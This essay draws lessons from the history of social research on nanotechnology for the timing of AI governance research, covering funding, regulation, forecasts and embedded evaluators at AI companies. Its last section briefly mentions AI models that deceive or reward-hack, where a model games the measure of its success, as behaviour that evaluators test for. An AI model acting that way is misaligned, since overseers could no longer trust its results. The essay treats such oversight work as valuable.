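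Youtie and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes that the centre created the network. The researchers might have found one another anyway. The centre's grant also paid for the study, and Fisher is one of its authors. *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) has even closer ties to the centre, because Fisher co-wrote it with David Guston, who directed the centre. It assesses engaged research partly by whether that research made scientists and engineers more reflective and responsive. People who ran a centre know it best, but they are badly placed to report that it made little difference.

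The centre built a useful network of scholars, but there is much less evidence that it changed the technology. Youtie and colleagues found that 35 per cent of citations to the centre's articles came from the physical and biological sciences, which is surprisingly high. But these citations don't show that laboratory work changed, because a chemist can cite a survey of public opinion in an opening paragraph and still run the same experiment.

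Their interviews come closer to showing an effect. Some environmental scientists had framed a paper on nanoparticles around products that children were likely to eat, because they wanted the work to matter to society. One of them said, "I don't know if it's CNS," before describing this change of outlook. The paper cited nothing by the centre, so counting citations would have missed any influence it had. The change was also limited to the choice of a research topic, and nobody has traced any effect through to a product.

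### What the laboratories could not use or decide

Much of the literature was also hard for a scientist to apply. Shumpert, Wolfe and colleagues (2014), in *Specificity and Engagement*, reviewed 91 ELSI publications on nanotechnology from 2003 to 2010. Almost 64 per cent treated nanotechnology as a single thing, and only about 10 per cent tied their concerns to particular materials or technologies. This matters because the risk depends on the material and how it is used. Single-walled carbon nanotubes are much more toxic than multi-walled ones. Medical staff readily use iron oxide nanomaterials to disinfect equipment but not to disinfect a patient's skin around a catheter.

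The sample grew out of 13 publications by early and often well-funded scholars, so it may not represent the whole field. But Shumpert and colleagues also interviewed 17 scientists at a nanomaterials centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and most said that societal issues played no part in their daily work. They expected other people to deal with them later, as products approached the market. Shumpert and colleagues do social research on nanotechnology themselves, and in 2014 they still ended by asking what exactly they wanted nanoscientists to do in response to it.

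The STIR studies avoided this vagueness by starting from one researcher's actual decision. But this means each study reaches only one laboratory, and many of the decisions that matter to the public are made outside laboratories.

In *Settling into the midstream?*, Bosso (2016) reviewed nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology and concluded that American regulation from decades earlier had shaped the outcome. Nanomaterials entered the market under laws that Congress had mostly passed between 1969 and 1976 with other chemicals in mind. The main one, the Toxic Substances Control Act, had exempted about 62,000 existing chemicals from systematic testing and let companies keep much of their data confidential. After a court ruling on asbestos in 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency did not try again to use the law to take a substance off the market. From 2008 to 2009, the agency ran a voluntary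 scheme to gather information on nanomaterials, but it produced very little.

Reflection in the laboratory could not have fixed that. Congress finally revised the law in 2016, and Bosso thinks the arrival of nanomaterials was part of the reason. This is probably the clearest case of concern about nanotechnology affecting a binding rule, and the change came through lobbying and legislation, with support from chemical firms as well as their critics.

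Bosso nevertheless doubts that a broad group of experts outside industry and government would be following these questions without NSF's money, and calls these experts "no trivial legacy". But Bosso also says that they are no substitute for an institution with a clear mandate, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, and that federal money for ELSI research specifically on nanotechnology had largely ended. Bosso expected people to stop treating nanotechnology as a single subject, because regulators and campaigners will treat a nanomaterial that delivers medicine to the brain as a drug.

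The network seems to have depended on its funding. On 24 July 2024 the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office held a workshop with ten social scientists, partly with the aim of "reinvigorating networks" between the initiative and social science. Few of the ten specialised in nanotechnology, partly because the organisers wanted to bring in new people. One idea discussed was that calls for research proposals could require or encourage scientists to include social scientists. Congress had asked for integrated research more than twenty years earlier, yet this still counted as a new idea.

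The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) considered whether the initiative should continue and in what form, and recommended sustaining and expanding its skilled workforce, tools and shared facilities. According to Nanotechnology Now's *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request*, the supplement of 9 April 2026 lists "responsible development" as one of five spending areas. That heading has long covered environmental, health and safety research as well as social research, so its inclusion does not show that anyone is still paying social scientists to work alongside nanotechnologists.

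## What the case suggests about timing AI governance research

To get from nanotechnology to advice about AI, one needs an argument that Bennett and Sarewitz don't make. It would go roughly like this:

1. Social research on nanotechnology began late.
2. It had less influence than it might have had, because it was late and had no route into decisions.
3. AI resembles nanotechnology in the respects that matter.
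4. So AI governance research should start early, and researchers should tie it to decisions.

The first step holds if "late" means later than the laboratory work, but it is much weaker if "late" means later than the public debate. The second step combines two explanations, timing and connection to decisions, and the evidence for them is unequal. The Human Genome Project funded social research early, but policymakers got little use out of it. Most of Fisher's laboratory studies recorded practical changes, if mainly modest ones, even though they came years after the launch of the NNI. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the connection to decisions matters more than the date. Starting early mainly means that more choices are still open when the findings arrive.

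It is also easy to waste. In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), a Greenpeace campaigner who had worked on nanotechnology governance wished people had worried less about the "ology" and more about working out which dangers were real, adding, "We probably lost ten years because of this." That is one person's impression, but it fits Nordmann's complaint that ethicists were spending their time on the wrong futures.

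### Who makes the comparison

Maynard and Dudley (2023), in an article for The Conversation, judge nanotechnology much more favourably than Bennett and Sarewitz do. They say its developers and funders worked with a wide range of scholars, activists and policymakers, and that the resulting partnerships and standards helped the field thrive. They find AI far more exclusionary. Their examples, from 2023, are the White House's preference for consulting chief executives and Senate hearings that favoured technical experts.

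The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bennett and Sarewitz complained mostly about the 1990s, whereas most of what Maynard and Dudley praise happened after 2000. If both are right, social research on nanotechnology was idle for a decade and then recovered, which is mildly reassuring about late starts.

But Maynard and Dudley don't establish that wide engagement caused the success. Their evidence is that many of today's technologies depend on nanoscale engineering, which might have been just as true without the engagement. Maynard also helped lead the work in question, as co-chair of a federal group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications. *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor*, an essay by a writer who studied the subject at university, instead credits patient public funding and chemists' ability to keep making useful materials after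 the popular picture of tiny robots had failed.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, use nanotechnology as a warning about division among experts. In 2003 Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in public about molecular machines. Stix and Maas think the quarrel left a caricature of the field and deprived its members of a chance to promote responsible development together. They fear something similar in AI policy, where some scholars focus on present harms such as biased algorithms and others on much more capable future systems. Policymakers who see the two groups quarrelling may start to treat them as competing lobbies. Stix and Maas propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an arrangement in which people agree on a practical policy without agreeing on the reasons for it.

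Nanotechnology is a weak example for this purpose. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about what chemistry allows, but Congress still passed the 2003 Act in the same year as their quarrel. Stix and Maas give a better example, the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. They agreed on concrete goals, kept up links with policymakers and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty on such defences. Their success is further evidence that it helps to have a route into decision-making.

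The late arrival of scholars is the part of the nanotechnology case most relevant to timing, but neither pair of authors bases an argument on it.

### Where AI differs

A loose analogy can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and its history. It finds that these lessons often came from the differences, since it is useful to know that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. An argument about when to start research needs a closer analogy, however, because it applies a claim about cause and effect in one field to another.

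AI governance research was not late in the way that social research on nanotechnology was. The works that Hatz discusses include a 2015 study by Katja Grace of the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to prevent nuclear catastrophe before anyone had built a bomb. By January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stix and Maas could already describe "a wave of scholarship" on AI policy. The scholars were early relative to the systems people now use, though very late relative to AI research as a whole, which dates from the 1950s. For most of that time, they would have had little to study.

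A second difference is the source of funding. The 2003 Act relied on conditions attached to federal money. *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor* gives a highest estimate of a little over $45 billion for NNI spending since 2001, and describes AI funding as mostly private and at least ten times as large. If Congress required every publicly funded AI laboratory to work with social scientists, the rule would reach many universities but miss most decisions about the largest models. Many of those decisions, such as whether to build a data centre, are also made outside any laboratory, where a social scientist working in one would have little influence. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that governance has to cover the finance and infrastructure behind AI before other organisations come to depend on them.

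AI is also further along than nanotechnology was in 2003, when most nanotechnology research was still at a precommercial stage. AI products are already in mass use, so in terms of Collingridge's dilemma, their effects are easier to observe but the technology is harder to change. Some uses of AI are at an earlier stage, though. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) recommends anticipatory governance for AI in the nuclear industry, where the vision behind current work is almost certainly of plants that no longer need people for safety. Social research on such plants can still start early, which is no longer possible for chatbots.

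Finally, speculation is less of a distraction for AI than it was for nanotechnology, whose self-copying machines were never built. Leading AI companies are trying to build machines that can do most of what people can, so Nordmann's objection to ethical work on remote possibilities has much less force here.

### How much AI research concerns society

AI governance research could start on time and still be too small. Several teams have measured how much AI research is about safety, a closely related subject. Semafor reported in 2024 that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put safety at 2 per cent of all AI research. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. They found that safety papers rose from about 35 (0.5 per cent) in 2020 to nearly 1,300 (6.4 per cent) in 2025.

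*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) classifies about 102,000 technical papers by whether their main question concerns society.

| Source | What the team counted | Out of | Share |
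|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | Safety research | All AI research | 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety papers, 2025 | Papers at ten conferences | 6.4% |
| Markus and colleagues | Papers with a societal main question, 2014 to 2024 | Technical AI papers, mostly computer science | 12% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | 12.5% |

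These percentages don't show a trend, because each team counted different work and divided by a different total. Comparing any of them with the 0.37 per cent of federal nanotechnology money that went to social research would be a worse mistake, because that figure is a share of spending and these are shares of papers. A philosopher's paper costs far less than training a large model, so social research could make up a tenth of the papers on AI but a tiny fraction of the budget.

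Much of this work also isn't the kind Bennett and Sarewitz wanted. Strauss and colleagues use the term "AI governance research" for technical and applied work on safety and reliability, including how developers align and test models. They found that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation or AI in medicine and finance.

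Silva and Oduro report that 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from their method, which put each paper in a single class and defined ethics research as research on harms to people and groups. A safety paper that focused on such harms was therefore likely to be classed as ethics. The same caution applies to the finding they care about most, that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race.

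Markus and colleagues also found that teams consisting only of computer scientists and engineers produced 49 per cent of the societal content in 2014 and 71 per cent in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent. These figures may overstate the fall, because the second category leaves out teams that also included a natural scientist or medical researcher. The sample also leaves out work that social scientists publish in their own journals. Still, the problem differs from the one nanotechnology had in the 1990s, because many people are now asking the social questions, but a shrinking share of the technical literature on them comes from people trained in the social sciences.

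Some AI governance research does have an intended user. GovAI, a research institute, says in its 2025 annual report that its mission is to help "decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced ...". It publishes analysis for them and also trains people, because government bodies are usually short of expertise. The training is sensible, since a finding is no use to an office where nobody can assess it. But having a user in mind doesn't guarantee influence. Bennett and Sarewitz point out that the genome programme was also supposed to develop policies.

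### How long a new centre would take

CNS-ASU opened in 2005, and its output began to rise in 2010. A centre for social research on AI that opened at the end of 2026 and followed the same schedule would reach that point in late 2031.

Forecasters disagree about whether that would be soon enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, the centre would become fully effective about four years too late to inform decisions about that step. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. On that forecast, the centre would become fully effective about nine years before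 full automation. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than replacing AI researchers, so the thirteen years between the two dates overstate the disagreement.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will have more influence on how quickly its effects arrive. If so, a 2031 study of how hospitals use AI could still be in time, even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

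The five-year lag comes from a single centre that had to organise itself from nothing, and an established institute could work much faster. Because the forecasts differ so widely, it makes sense to fund short studies now for decisions due in the next year or two, and slower work for institutions that may still be adapting in the 2030s. If the shortest forecasts are right, much of the slower work will be wasted. But CNS-ASU started with a $6.2 million grant, and risking a sum like that would be a small price for having the research ready if those forecasts are wrong.

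One argument for waiting is that future AI systems may differ so much from present ones that today's research won't apply. Stix and Maas doubt that many people firmly hold this view, and they suspect that policy research stays useful for longer than this view implies. A stronger reply comes from Toby Ord's study, described by Hatz, of how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that an AI project couldn't safely put off its safety research until just before it built a powerful system, because its ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind and it would have very little time left.

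Hatz also discusses work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered plans for international control of atomic energy that would normally have seemed naive. The plans failed. Politicians were willing to listen for only a few years, and a proposal worked out after that would have come too late.

Early action also doesn't require knowing the right rules in advance. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recommends starting with rules about process, which make it easier to identify and study risks and so improve later decisions. This matters a great deal for AI because companies hold much of the evidence.

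### Evaluators inside AI companies

The closest parallel in AI to Fisher's visiting social scientists is a small number of outside evaluators who work inside companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would have access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

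In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are still better than those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of the GPT-5.6 Sol model before it was published.

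The right to publish a conclusion is less useful without the right to publish the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but can't check that evidence themselves.

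Access varies too. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said outside researchers would get. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, half the length of one of Fisher's laboratory studies. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success.

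These evaluators have regular contact with people who can act on their findings, which most social research on nanotechnology lacked. But they ask narrower questions than Fisher's visitors did, mostly whether a model behaves as it should and whether the company's safeguards would catch it if it didn't. METR's study of Anthropic is a partial exception, since the speed at which a company's researchers work concerns the organisation as well as the model.

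A model could pass every such test and still put people out of work or leave students unable to write without it. These effects depend on who uses the model, for what and for how long, so testing it before release can't show whether they will occur. Strauss and colleagues point out that businesses that build their own products on a model may not include the safeguards in the developer's app. In 2025 they noted that Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models, covered the consumer app but not this business traffic.

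Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have structured access to usage logs and similar records, probably with some legal protection, since disclosure could expose companies to lawsuits. A sociologist with that access could study AI's effects while the developer was still able to change the product. Companies have a reason to resist, because the findings might count against something they already sell.
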